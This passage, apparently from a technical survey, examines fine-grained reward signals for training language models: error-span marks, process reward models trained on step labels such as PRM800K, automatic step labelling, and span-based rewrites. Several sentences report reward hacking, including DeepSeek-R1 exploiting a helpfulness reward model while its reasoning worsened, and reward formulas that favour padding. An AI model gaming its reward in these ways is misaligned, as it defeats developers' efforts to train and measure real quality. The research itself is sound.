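The answer's total reward is 0.48. "At new moon" receives the same relevance reward as the whole opening clause only because a comma follows the phrase. If training has doubled a token's probability, the KL penalty on that token is 0.3 × log 2 ≈ 0.21, more than two-thirds of the reward for a relevant clause.

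A reward on the last token of a sentence also has to affect the earlier words that led to it. When a reward is higher or lower than PPO's second network predicted, PPO passes the difference back to earlier tokens and shrinks it at every step. In this setup it shrinks by 5% per token, assuming future rewards carry no other discount. The difference at the end of a false sentence therefore keeps about 60% of its size ten tokens back and 8% fifty tokens back. Most of the penalty falls on the false sentence, some on the text just before it, and none on the text after it.

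### What the labels cost

Annotators took about six minutes per question to mark error spans and about the same to rank answers, and earned about $1.65 per question for either task. For the 2,853 training questions, that comes to about 285 hours and $4,700 each. ASQA's annotators took about 15 minutes to write an answer from scratch, and at that rate the same questions would take about 713 hours. Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-grained feedback costs no more than ranking.

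That is true per question, but the two tasks covered different amounts of text. In six minutes, an annotator either ranked four answers, making six comparisons, or marked and corrected a single answer. Ranking therefore took about a minute and a half per answer, a quarter of the time for marking. Matching the total time, as the study did, is still the sensible comparison for a developer with a fixed budget. But ranking only two answers per question would probably take less time than marking one. The six minutes of marking also include a correction that two of the three reward models never use.

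The marking also depended on a human-written reference answer, which annotators could see in both tasks. The instructions counted background information as crucial only if the reference included it. The researchers provided the reference so that their annotators would interpret each question as ASQA's had, and they say the method shouldn't need one in practice. But without one, annotators would have to decide for themselves what a complete answer contains, which would probably take longer and lead to more disagreement.

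### Agreement and reward-model accuracy

Annotators agreed on 83% of clauses for relevance, 92% of sentences for factuality and 85% of answers for completeness. The study gives no chance-corrected figures, but the label counts allow rough estimates. The counts also give the accuracy of a reward model that always guesses the more common label.

| Judgement | Annotators agreed | Approximate kappa | Reward model accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
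|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the clause relevant? | 83% | 0.66 | 69.6% | 52% |
| Is the sentence factual? | 92% | 0.82 at most | 77.8% | 68% |
| Is the answer complete? | 85% | 0.60 | 70.9% (on pairs) | 50% |
| Which answer is better overall? | Not reported | | 57.2% | 50% |

These kappas are well above the figure of about 0.45 for InstructGPT's rankings. Wu and colleagues say their own annotators also agreed more on marks than on rankings, but they give no number for rankings. The claim is plausible given the results of *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (Sachdeva, Song and colleagues, 2024). Experts with degrees in the relevant field chose between pairs of long answers, and their average alpha was only 0.36, ranging from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law.

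The reward models trained on marked errors do better than the one trained on rankings, though by less than their raw accuracy suggests. The factuality model scores 20 points higher than the ranking model, but guessing "no error" every time would already score about 68% on the factuality task. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy each model closes, which is 36% for relevance, 30% for factuality, 42% for completeness and 14% for ranking.

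The completeness figure needs more caution. Its training labels came from a word-matching program, and if the test labels did too, the model was predicting a fixed rule's output, which may be easier than predicting a person's opinion. The ranking model's 57.2% accuracy is also poor compared with that of InstructGPT's ranking model, which predicted its contractors' choices 72% of the time. The four answers to each question came from the same small model and may have differed little, so many choices could have been nearly arbitrary. The study shows that marks beat rankings with under 3,000 questions and a small reward model, but not whether they still would with plentiful rankings and more varied answers.

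### Moving the reward without changing its total

The question-answering experiment changes both what the reward measures and where in the text it is applied. A second experiment in the same study comes closer to changing only the location. In it, GPT-2 large, a 2019 language model, continued prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The reward came from Perspective, a toxicity detector that was trained on millions of human ratings and scores text from 0 to 1.

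In one version, the model received a single reward at the end, equal to one minus the toxicity of the whole text. In the other, it received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity since the previous sentence. Suppose the toxicity is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.7 after the second and 0.6 after the third. Starting from a toxicity of zero, the sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and +0.1, which add up to −0.6. The single reward would be 0.4. The single reward is always 1 more than the sum of the sentence rewards, so both versions rank finished texts the same way and differ only in when the model receives the reward.

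The researchers sampled four continuations of each prompt and averaged the worst toxicity score across prompts. This average was 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 with a single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards also hurt fluency less. Perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text, was 9.58 for the original model, 11.75 with the single reward and 9.77 with sentence rewards. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards than with the single reward.

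Each version had its own tuned settings, and the one with sentence rewards had a weaker KL penalty. These settings probably don't explain the result, because a weaker penalty normally lowers toxicity but makes the text less fluent, and here both toxicity and fluency improved. A larger concern is that Perspective supplied both the reward and the final toxicity score, and no person read the output.

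Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, did have people evaluate the translations. Their reward came from xCOMET, an automatic metric that predicts error spans and their severity, and they applied it either word by word or as one score for the whole translation. Two professional translators rated the methods about equally on 200 mostly short texts. In a second test, with a different model and texts up to ten times as long, word-level rewards scored 2.3 points higher out of 100, and the advantage was clearest on the longest texts. This fits the idea that where the reward is placed matters more as outputs get longer.

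In the same experiments, the benefit of word-level training depended on the numbers attached to each label. With the standard translation penalties, which run from 0 for a correct word to −25 for a critical error, word-level training from English to French did no better than supervised fine-tuning (85.97 against 86.01 on COMET). With a gentler scale, from 8 for a correct word to 1 for a critical error, it reached 87.17. Wu and colleagues also chose their values of +1 and −1, and they didn't report trying others.

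None of this requires people to mark spans. Perspective and xCOMET score text automatically, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) learns token-level scores from rankings of whole responses.

### The comparison with ranking

For the main evaluation, the same annotators marked errors in answers to 200 test questions. They found fewer factual and relevance errors in answers from the model trained on marks than in those from the model trained on rankings. Training on rankings also reduced factual errors, but it made the answers more irrelevant and repetitive than before.

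The annotators also compared answers directly for completeness, and when one answer came from the ranking-trained model, they compared overall quality too. A sign test, which ignores ties, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the two models were equally good.

| Model trained on marks, compared with | Better | Tied | Worse | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
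| SFT on 1,000 answers (completeness) | 23.0% | 65.5% | 11.5% | About 1% |
| SFT on all 3,853 answers (completeness) | 22.0% | 61.0% | 17.0% | 31% |
| Training on rankings (completeness) | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% | About 1% |
| Training on rankings (overall quality) | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% | 29% |

The improvement in completeness over the ranking-trained model is probably real, but the lead in overall quality, 61 wins to 49 losses, could easily be chance. The true share of wins among untied answers could be from about 46% to 65%. The same win and loss rates would have been statistically significant on about 600 questions.

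The overall comparison is the only human measure here that doesn't use the marking scheme's categories. The annotators counted relevance and factual errors by the definitions that the reward models had learned, which favours the model trained on marks. The ranking-trained model had been optimised for overall quality, but it didn't win on that measure either. It seems that training on marks reduced the kinds of error they described but barely affected annotators' overall preference.

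Wu and colleagues were surprised that their method did better than supervised fine-tuning with all 3,853 human-written answers, which had cost far more to collect. On completeness, its lead could also be due to chance. The annotators could see those human-written answers when they marked and corrected the model's output, so some of the information in them reached the reward models too.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing where the errors were. The model trained on marks also had a separate reward model for each kind of error, one of which relied on corrections, and the reward weights were chosen by a search on the development set. The researchers didn't test a version that makes the same judgements but adds them into one reward at the end of the answer. The effect of the corrections is a little clearer, because the researchers also tried training without the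 completeness model, which used them. As scored by the factuality model itself, the share of sentences free of factual errors rose from 73.5% to 79.9% without the completeness model and to 82.5% with it, so most of the gain in factuality came without the corrections.

### Competing rewards and the choice of weights

Using three reward models requires choosing how much weight to give each one. The researchers varied the weight on relevance while keeping the other two fixed, and in a separate test they removed one reward model at a time. The first two result columns in the table show the share of segments that the reward models classified as error-free.

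| Training setup | Relevant clauses | Factual sentences | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test questions** | | | | |
| Relevance weight 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| Relevance weight 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| Relevance weight 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |
| **Development questions** | | | | |
| All three reward models | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
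| No relevance model | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality model | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness model | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

A small change in the relevance weight changes the answers substantially, and the reward formula suggests why. A true but irrelevant two-clause sentence copied from the passages gains 0.5 for factuality and loses the relevance weight once for each clause. Adding it therefore changes the total reward by −0.3 when the relevance weight is 0.4, by −0.1 when it is 0.3, and by +0.1 when it is 0.2. At 0.2, padding raises the reward even before the completeness model adds its own reward for covering more of the passages.

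Without the relevance model, nothing penalizes padding. When asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that capsized off Italy in 2012, the model described the salvage at length and gave the total cost of the disaster twice. Without the factuality model, it answered directly but incorrectly, giving the $2 billion cost of the whole disaster as the cost of raising the ship.

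The relevance and completeness rewards also conflicted during training. The relevance reward rose for the first 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward fell and then rose. Factuality improved throughout. Wu and colleagues compare relevance and completeness to precision and recall, the trade-off between including only what belongs and leaving nothing out.

The reward models' mistakes also affect this trade-off. Wu and colleagues looked at 20 clauses on which the relevance model disagreed with the annotators, and all 20 contained background information that could reasonably be judged relevant or irrelevant. The factuality model tended to make mistakes when the answer reworded the passages instead of copying them. Training a language model on its rewards would therefore encourage copying, which also makes answers long and irrelevant.

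The researchers present adjustable weights as an advantage because a developer can produce shorter or fuller answers without collecting new labels. The weights also give the developer a decision that annotators would otherwise make. An annotator who ranks two answers decides, for each pair, how much a missing fact matters relative to a digression, whereas with separate reward models annotators only report the faults and the developer decides how much each one counts.

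Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found the same weakness in a newer system whose labels come from an automatic checker. Its reward counts any claim that the evidence supports, relevant or not, and 36% of the biographies it wrote contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the request. The researchers also tried to reproduce five methods of training for factuality, not including Wu and colleagues', and could not fully reproduce any of them. One of the five, FactAlign, learns from labels on individual sentences, as Wu and colleagues' factuality model does. The released version improved on its base model, but a retrained one got slightly worse, apparently because the retraining left out a set of general questions.

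Adding the rewards together also means that a token's credit can include rewards that have nothing to do with it. The clause about astronauts in the Moon answer gets +0.2 because its reward for factuality is larger than its penalty for irrelevance. Since PPO passes rewards backwards, the penalty for the false sentence after it also lowers that clause's credit. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) compares two ways of training with several rewards, on tasks such as writing database queries. One gives every token the sum of all the rewards' credit, and the other gives each reward's credit only to the tokens it depends on. The second did better on average on all three tasks and all six models tested. Wu and colleagues' formula is between the two, because it places each reward at the end of the segment it applies to but adds together any rewards that fall on the same token.

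### Reuse and extension since 2023

Nobody seems to have repeated the original comparison with new human labels and a current model. Researchers have mostly reused the dataset, QA-Feedback, and its three reward models. *Bone Soups* (2025) and *Merge and Guide* (2025) both use them to test ways of balancing relevance, factuality and completeness by merging models. Errors in the reward models affect any result that relies on them, and the relevance model disagrees with annotators on three clauses in ten.

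The clearest extension to a released system is TranslateGemma, a translation model. The Google Translate Research Team's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on error spans that professional translators marked for WMT between 2020 and 2023. The spans it predicts become token-level rewards, weighted by severity. The team adds the credit from these to the credit from rewards for the whole translation, much as the formula above adds the completeness reward to the others. Professional translators then marked errors in the output of the largest TranslateGemma model and of Gemma 3, the model it started from. TranslateGemma had clearly fewer or milder errors in seven of ten language pairs. The two models were about equal in the two pairs that translate into German, and TranslateGemma was worse from Japanese to English because it mistranslated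 names.

This shows that span rewards learned from human marks can be part of a large training run, but not how much they contribute. TranslateGemma also used new supervised fine-tuning and four other reward models, and the paper reports no version trained without the span rewards. One of the other four also marks spans, penalising phrases that a native speaker wouldn't use, but it is a prompted language model that uses no human marks.

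New human marks on general answers are rarer, and researchers have used them differently. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, turn them into pairs of responses for preference tuning. Sachdeva and colleagues use them to repair answers. Their experts marked about 1,800 error spans in answers that Reddit users and GPT-4 had written to 698 questions. They then trained a model to find the sentences where an answer was incomplete and explain what was missing. A language model used that feedback to revise the answer. People preferred the revised answers 84% of the time.

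Their marks also suggest that the mix of errors has changed since T5-large. Both the human and the GPT-4 answers scored well on factuality and relevance, the two categories for which Wu and colleagues gave rewards within the answer. The experts mainly complained about missing information and unhelpful references, including web links that GPT-4 had made up. A false link is easy to mark and penalise where it appears, but Wu and colleagues' system scored missing information only at the end of the answer.

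## Labelling each reasoning step: PRM800K

Mathematics is a good subject for measuring how much a reward model improves when its training labels show where a mistake is, because worked solutions already come in steps and most steps are plainly right or wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI compared two kinds of reward model on such solutions. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from one label per solution, usually whether the final answer matches the answer key. A process reward model (PRM) learns from a label on every step. The team released its human step labels as the PRM800K dataset.

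### Collecting the labels

The problems came from MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. A version of GPT-4, fine-tuned to write one step per line, produced the solutions. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the team didn't want to bias them towards one method. They could give a step one of three labels:

- **Neutral:** the step is correct and reasonable in context, and any calculation in it is easy to verify.
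- **Positive:** the step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the answer.
- **Negative:** anything else.

Under these instructions, a correct step is negative if it skips too much working. The paper's main text describes "neutral" more loosely, as a label for ambiguous cases such as a subtly misleading step.

In the first phase, which supplied about 5% of the labels, labellers judged several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all were bad. They spent much of their time on long, repetitive solutions. In the second phase, they judged finished solutions and stopped at the first negative step. Stopping there keeps the comparison with outcome labels simple, because both kinds of label show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and step labels add only its location. Lightman and colleagues also argue that it keeps the human effort similar. Without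 an answer key, a person has to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct.

The team chose to label "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM scored highly but which ended in a wrong answer. The PRM must therefore have scored at least one step wrongly in each. Because of this selection, only 14% of the labelled solutions end in a correct answer. Labelling took ten rounds, and the team used a retrained PRM to select the solutions for each.

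To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. Each round then included another 10 to 20 problems as hidden checks against the researchers' labels, and the team dropped people whose agreement fell too low. The paper doesn't report how often labellers agreed with one another or what the labels cost.

The full release has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. About 800,000 labels remain after removing the quality checks and the steps that labellers couldn't judge. These cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, including 4,500 problems from the MATH test set, which left 500 for testing.

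### From step labels to a solution score

The PRM reads a solution and, at the last token of each step, predicts that step's label. If $z_t$ is the label of step $t$, $y_{1:t}$ is the solution up to that step, and $T'$ is the first negative step (or the last step if there is none), training minimises

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T'}\log p(z_t\mid x,y_{1:t})$$

At test time the model scores every step, and the score of the solution is the product

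$$\text{score}(x,y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted probability that step $t$ is positive or neutral. The product is an estimate of the probability that the whole solution is free of mistakes.

Suppose the problem asks for the sum of all multiples of 7 up to 100. The label column shows what a labeller would record, and the probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Step | Label | $p_t$ |
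|---|---|---|
| 1. The multiples run from 7 to 98. | Positive | 0.98 |
| 2. 98 = 14 × 7, so there are 14 of them. | Positive | 0.96 |
| 3. Their average is (7 + 98) / 2 = 52. | Negative | 0.20 |
| 4. The sum is therefore 14 × 52. | None | 0.60 |
| 5. 14 × 52 = 728, so the answer is 728. | None | 0.70 |

The correct average is 52.5, and the correct answer is 735. The incorrect solution scores 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.70 ≈ 0.08. A correct version with step probabilities of 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.97 would score about 0.81, so the PRM would rank it higher.

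The same solution gets a single outcome label, "incorrect". The ORM learns to predict that label at every token, even in steps 1 and 2, which are right, so it has the same credit-assignment problem as a reward model trained on rankings. If a second error had cancelled the first and produced 735, the outcome label would have been "correct", but step 3 would still have been labelled negative.

Multiplying step probabilities slightly penalises long solutions. Five steps at 0.97 each give 0.86, and ten give 0.74. Using the lowest step probability instead avoids this, but the choice made little difference. The PRM's results stayed between 77.4% and 78.2% with either method, whether neutral steps were counted as good or bad.

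### The main comparison

Those percentages come from a test called best-of-N. The generator writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and a program checks the final answer. The researchers didn't train the generator on the rewards, so the experiment measures how well each reward model chooses solutions but doesn't test whether a language model would learn well from its rewards.

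The 2024 conference version of *Let's Verify Step by Step* reports that, with 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM chose a correct answer on 78.2% of the 500 test problems and the ORM on 72.4%. Taking the most common answer, with no reward model, gave 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%. Current models solve such problems easily, so the scores themselves are now only of historical interest.

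The comparison at this scale isn't a fair test of the labels. The ORM learned from 100 random solutions per problem, while the PRM learned from a set about a tenth as large, chosen to expose its weaknesses. The ORM's training data also included solutions labelled correct that had reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

### A large reward model in place of the labellers

To compare the labels alone, the team needed many more of them than it could afford to buy from people, so it used the large PRM as the labeller. A much smaller generator, pretrained with about 200 times less computing power, wrote between 1 and 200 solutions to each problem. The researchers then trained small reward models on the same solutions with three kinds of label:

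- **Step labels from the large PRM,** up to the first step it judged wrong. A step counted as wrong if the large PRM gave "negative" a probability above 20%. The team set the bar this low because the model leaned towards approving steps.
- **One label per solution from the large PRM,** "correct" only if it approved every step.
- **One label per solution from the answer key.**

When each small reward model chose among 500 solutions, the models trained on step labels did best at every training-set size. Among the models trained on one label per solution, those using the large PRM's labels did better than those using labels from the answer key, probably because the large PRM rejected solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

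The team tested selecting convincing wrong answers for labelling in the same way. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem, and the wrong solutions with the highest scores made up 80% of the training set. The team estimated that random selection would have needed 2.6 times as many labels for the same result. Retraining the selecting model during the process, as in the real data collection, was unstable and gave no improvement.

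One judge supplied both the step labels and the whole-solution labels, so the experiment separates the value of knowing where an error is from the quality of the judgement. Wu and colleagues' comparison of error marks with rankings couldn't separate the two. The answer key decides the final score, so the test isn't circular.

It shows much less about human labels. The large PRM was trained on human labels, so it probably repeats errors that people share, but it always labels the same step the same way. People get tired, misread things and disagree with one another. A small model may also find it easier to imitate labels from a larger, related model than labels from a person. Human labels with the same average accuracy could therefore be less useful for training the small model.

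The large PRM's mistakes may also have harmed the whole-solution labels more than the step labels. If it wrongly rejected 2% of correct steps, it would reject 18% of flawless ten-step solutions, but its labels on the steps before each false alarm would still be right. This can't explain the lead over the answer key, which doesn't make that kind of error.

The experiment compares reward models trained on equal numbers of solutions, so it also doesn't account for the price of labels. Step labels are more expensive because a person needs time to judge each step, whereas a program can check a final answer for almost nothing.

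### Similar answers, fewer reasoning errors

A year earlier, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) had found much less difference in final answers. The DeepMind researchers used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. They counted wrong final answers and also reasoning errors, meaning solutions with a correct final answer but at least one wrong step. In one such solution, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right number of face masks.

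They mainly compared training on demonstrations with training on final answers. They fine-tuned one model on human-written solutions, and trained another by repeatedly keeping its own solutions that reached the right answer. They also collected step labels for a PRM. Annotators, who could see a reference solution, marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model solutions. Every step from the mistake onwards counted as wrong, which gave 9,856 step labels in total. Each system wrote 96 solutions per problem and chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model.

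| Trained on | Chose with | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The reasoning-error rates are noisy because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. With majority voting, the rates were 7.9% and 4.8% if both raters had to see an error, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one was enough. The rate was lower with human-written solutions in both cases.

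The last two rows give the closest test of step labels, and they hardly differ. The gap of 0.9 points in reasoning errors is about two solutions in 200. Most of the improvement came from the human-written solutions and from using any reward model. The PRM also started from the ORM's parameters, so it had already learned from outcome labels.

Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason for the small gap. The ORM was trained only on final answers, yet its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own outcome labels only 77% of the time. Recognising a bad step was apparently easier for it than working out the answer. There are also theoretical reasons to think that outcome labels can be enough. The researchers warn that this may apply only to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

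Lightman and colleagues attribute the two studies' different results to the amount of labelling. In their small-scale experiment, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, which is roughly the mix Uesato and colleagues had. When both were plentiful, step labels worked better. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also differed in the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the models.

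### Step labels without people

Few developers could afford to collect another dataset like PRM800K, so researchers began generating step labels automatically. In one method, called rollouts or Monte Carlo estimation, a model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step is labelled by how often those attempts reach the right answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a set of more than 1.5 million such labels, made without human annotation. In the other method, a strong language model judges each step directly.

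Rollouts measure whether a solution can still succeed, not whether the step is correct. In step 3 of the example, the average is wrong, but if a model continuing from there notices the mistake and reaches 735, the method may label the step correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats such self-correction as a main source of error. The opposite error occurs on hard problems, where a model can fail repeatedly from a correct step. Rollouts also use a lot of computing. At eight per step, a ten-step solution needs 80.

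In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared human labels with both automatic methods. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on each kind of label. In one test, ProcessBench, a PRM has to identify the first wrong step in a solution or determine that there is none. The F1 score combines its accuracy on solutions with errors and on those without.

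| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Correct choices, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, despite having the smallest training set. The model judge and the rollouts labelled the same solutions, so the gap between their results comes from the labels. The human-labelled set, PRM800K, contains different solutions, written by GPT-4, which may account for some of its lead. The PRM trained on rollout labels did best on easy word problems and worst on the hardest competition problems, where it wrongly reported an error in nearly half of the flawless solutions.

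The order reverses in the last column, but the differences there are tiny, and a simple majority vote beat all three with 66.2%. Best-of-8 also checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning counts as correct. The researchers found wrong steps in many solutions with correct answers, especially on harder problems. The PRM trained on human labels detected 38% of these cases, while one trained on Math-Shepherd, a public set of rollout labels, detected 4%.

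Human labels aren't indispensable, though. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the judge and the rollouts agreed on the location of the error. This removed about 60% of the data, but a PRM trained on the rest was as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. The 7-billion-parameter PRM they released, which was trained on labels filtered this way, scored 73.5 on finding errors, well above the 56.5 for a PRM trained on PRM800K. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model they prompted to check each solution, scored 87.9.

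Outside mathematics, automatic step labels have worked less well. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) confirmed that PRMs beat ORMs when both were trained on PRM800K. The advantage disappeared when they trained both on questions from 14 subjects, with step labels from a language model. The best verifier learned from outcome labels and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Lee and colleagues attribute the PRMs' weaker results to errors in the step labels and the length of the solutions. Each extra step gives the PRM another chance to be wrong, and a solution still gets a low score if it contains a mistake that is later corrected. The rule of stopping at the first error worked better for the short solutions of 2023 than it does for models that routinely check and revise their work.

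### Cost and accuracy on harder work

Judging a step now takes longer, because solutions to the problems that challenge current models are harder to follow. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade the answers that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 gave to olympiad-level problems, most of which required proofs. Grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions took more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or about 16 minutes a step. At that rate, PRM800K's 800,000 labels would have taken some 215,000 hours, but its problems were easier and each label surely took far less time.

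Model judges can save most of this time. *ProofVerifier* (2026) estimates that experts would need at least 1,200 hours to label a training set of about 20,000 proofs. It instead kept the labels on which several models agreed and had people check samples from each part of the data, which took under 100 hours.

The reliability of such labels depends on the task and the judge. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 scored 86.5% at judging individual steps, while the largest PRM from the Qwen team scored 55.8%. These scores average a judge's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so guessing would score 50%. The weaker judges failed mainly by approving nearly every step. These judges date from 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

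Other checks have covered different kinds of work:

| Task | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing software tests | Rollout labels, with human corrections | People changed 46 of 450 labels (10%) |
| Answering questions by searching | A model's step labels, with a human audit | 84% agreement |
| Agents using tools | Two human experts | 89% agreement, kappa 0.77 |
| Agents using tools | Three models, with the final human labels | 67% to 72% agreement |

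The first row comes from *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), the second from *PRO-Step* (2026) and the last two from *AgentProcessBench* (2026). For the first row, people reviewed existing labels, which may have made them less inclined to disagree. The experts' kappa of 0.77 is far above the roughly 0.45 for InstructGPT's rankings.

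Two models can also disagree about what counts as a good step. In another audit in *PRO-Step*, a second model agreed closely with the first on whether answers were right (kappa 0.82), but barely on whether a reasoning step added anything useful (0.12). *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that automatic verifiers also agreed with people less about how an agent had worked than about whether it had succeeded.

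### Step labels after the move to checkable answers

Developers now train many reasoning models directly on whether the final answer is right, with no learned reward model. An influential example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's developers gave up on PRMs early in the project because they found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct, and because they expected the model to learn to exploit a PRM's mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows that the model did learn to exploit a different reward model, one for helpfulness, getting higher scores while its reasoning got worse.

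*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for judging whether whole solutions were correct also became better at checking individual steps, much as Uesato and colleagues' ORM had.

But checking the reasoning still helps. *PRIME* (2026) compared training on final answers alone with training that also used a model judge's verdict on whether the reasoning was valid. Adding the verdict raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter model. No person labelled the reasoning during that training. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that other researchers have replaced human step labels with formal verification tools.

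In published work, people still label steps, but mostly to test models and check automatic labels. *Hard2Verify* and *AgentProcessBench*, for example, are test sets. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) say in *Annotrace* that every study of why agents fail begins with someone labelling records of the agents' work by hand. For *Counsel* (2026), people spent 20 to 30 minutes per agent run reviewing the errors that models had flagged. Most of what the leading companies buy for training is not public.

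Annotators increasingly see a model's assessment while doing this labelling. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), annotators judge proofs up to the first fatal error while seeing several models' predictions of where that error is. They are told not to trust the predictions, but the predictions could still influence them, which would make errors that both people and models miss harder to detect.

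## Turning liked and disliked passages into rewritten responses

A mark or a step label shows where a fault is but doesn't supply the right text. A correction supplies it, but in the translation study it took people about five times as long. In CH-Wang and colleagues' method, people highlight what they like and dislike in a response and say why, and the language model then rewrites the disliked passages. The versions before and after each rewrite form a preference pair.

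### From marks to a chain of rewrites

The responses came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, which answered demanding questions about a document such as a news article or a restaurant review. In a pilot, three annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and explained why in their own words. The researchers sorted the explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, from factual errors to "I just disagree with it". Four new annotators then read the responses in pairs, highlighted passages, ticked the reasons that applied and chose the better response in each pair.

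The dataset has 277 responses with 1,303 disliked spans, or 4.7 per response, and only 145 liked ones. The annotators highlighted about 115,000 words in all, or roughly 80 per span, so their marks are much coarser than the translators' marks on single words.

The same Llama model writes the rewrites, using the question, the document, the marked response and the annotator's reasons. It has to fix one disliked span at a time, from left to right, and output the whole response after each fix. It may also change nearby words if the fix requires it. An edit-distance check rejects chains in which one step makes several separate changes, and the model retries them.

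Suppose the question is why the Moon has phases. The model's answer, $a^0$, begins "The Sun lights half of the Moon" and continues with three sentences that the annotator dislikes. One adds nothing useful, one is false and one lacks detail.

| Version | Second sentence | Third sentence | Fourth sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^0$ | People have wondered about its phases for centuries. | At new moon, the Earth's shadow covers it. | At full moon, it looks different. |
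| $a^1$ | **As the Moon goes round the Earth, we see more or less of that half.** | At new moon, the Earth's shadow covers it. | At full moon, it looks different. |
| $a^2$ | As the Moon goes round the Earth, we see more or less of that half. | **At new moon, that half faces away from us.** | At full moon, it looks different. |
| $a^3$ | As the Moon goes round the Earth, we see more or less of that half. | At new moon, that half faces away from us. | **At full moon, that half faces us.** |

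The chain yields three stepwise pairs, each written with the rejected version first: $(a^0,a^1)$, $(a^1,a^2)$ and $(a^2,a^3)$. CH-Wang and colleagues also tried training on the first edit alone, $(a^0,a^1)$, and on the two ends of the chain, $(a^0,a^3)$.

In the first pair, the chosen version still makes the false claim about the Earth's shadow. The rejected version makes the same claim, so this does little harm in a comparison, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on $a^1$ would teach the model the error. The researchers used only the final version of each response for SFT.

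### What the marks cost

The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of responses. At that rate, marking all 277 responses takes about 17.5 hours. Ranking alone took 419 seconds per pair. The extra 36 seconds is surprisingly little time to mark about ten spans and tick nearly four reasons for each, so the marking must have replaced some of the thinking that ranking needs anyway. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that, because the questions and answers were long, people already had to work out their reasons to choose between them. Marking would probably add proportionally more time to easier comparisons.

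The researchers also calculate that their method is more than nine times as fast per preference pair. A ranking yields one pair, while two marked responses yield an average of 10.4, including the one from the ranking. But they warn against simply counting pairs, and their results support this.

### Whether disagreement about spans is noise

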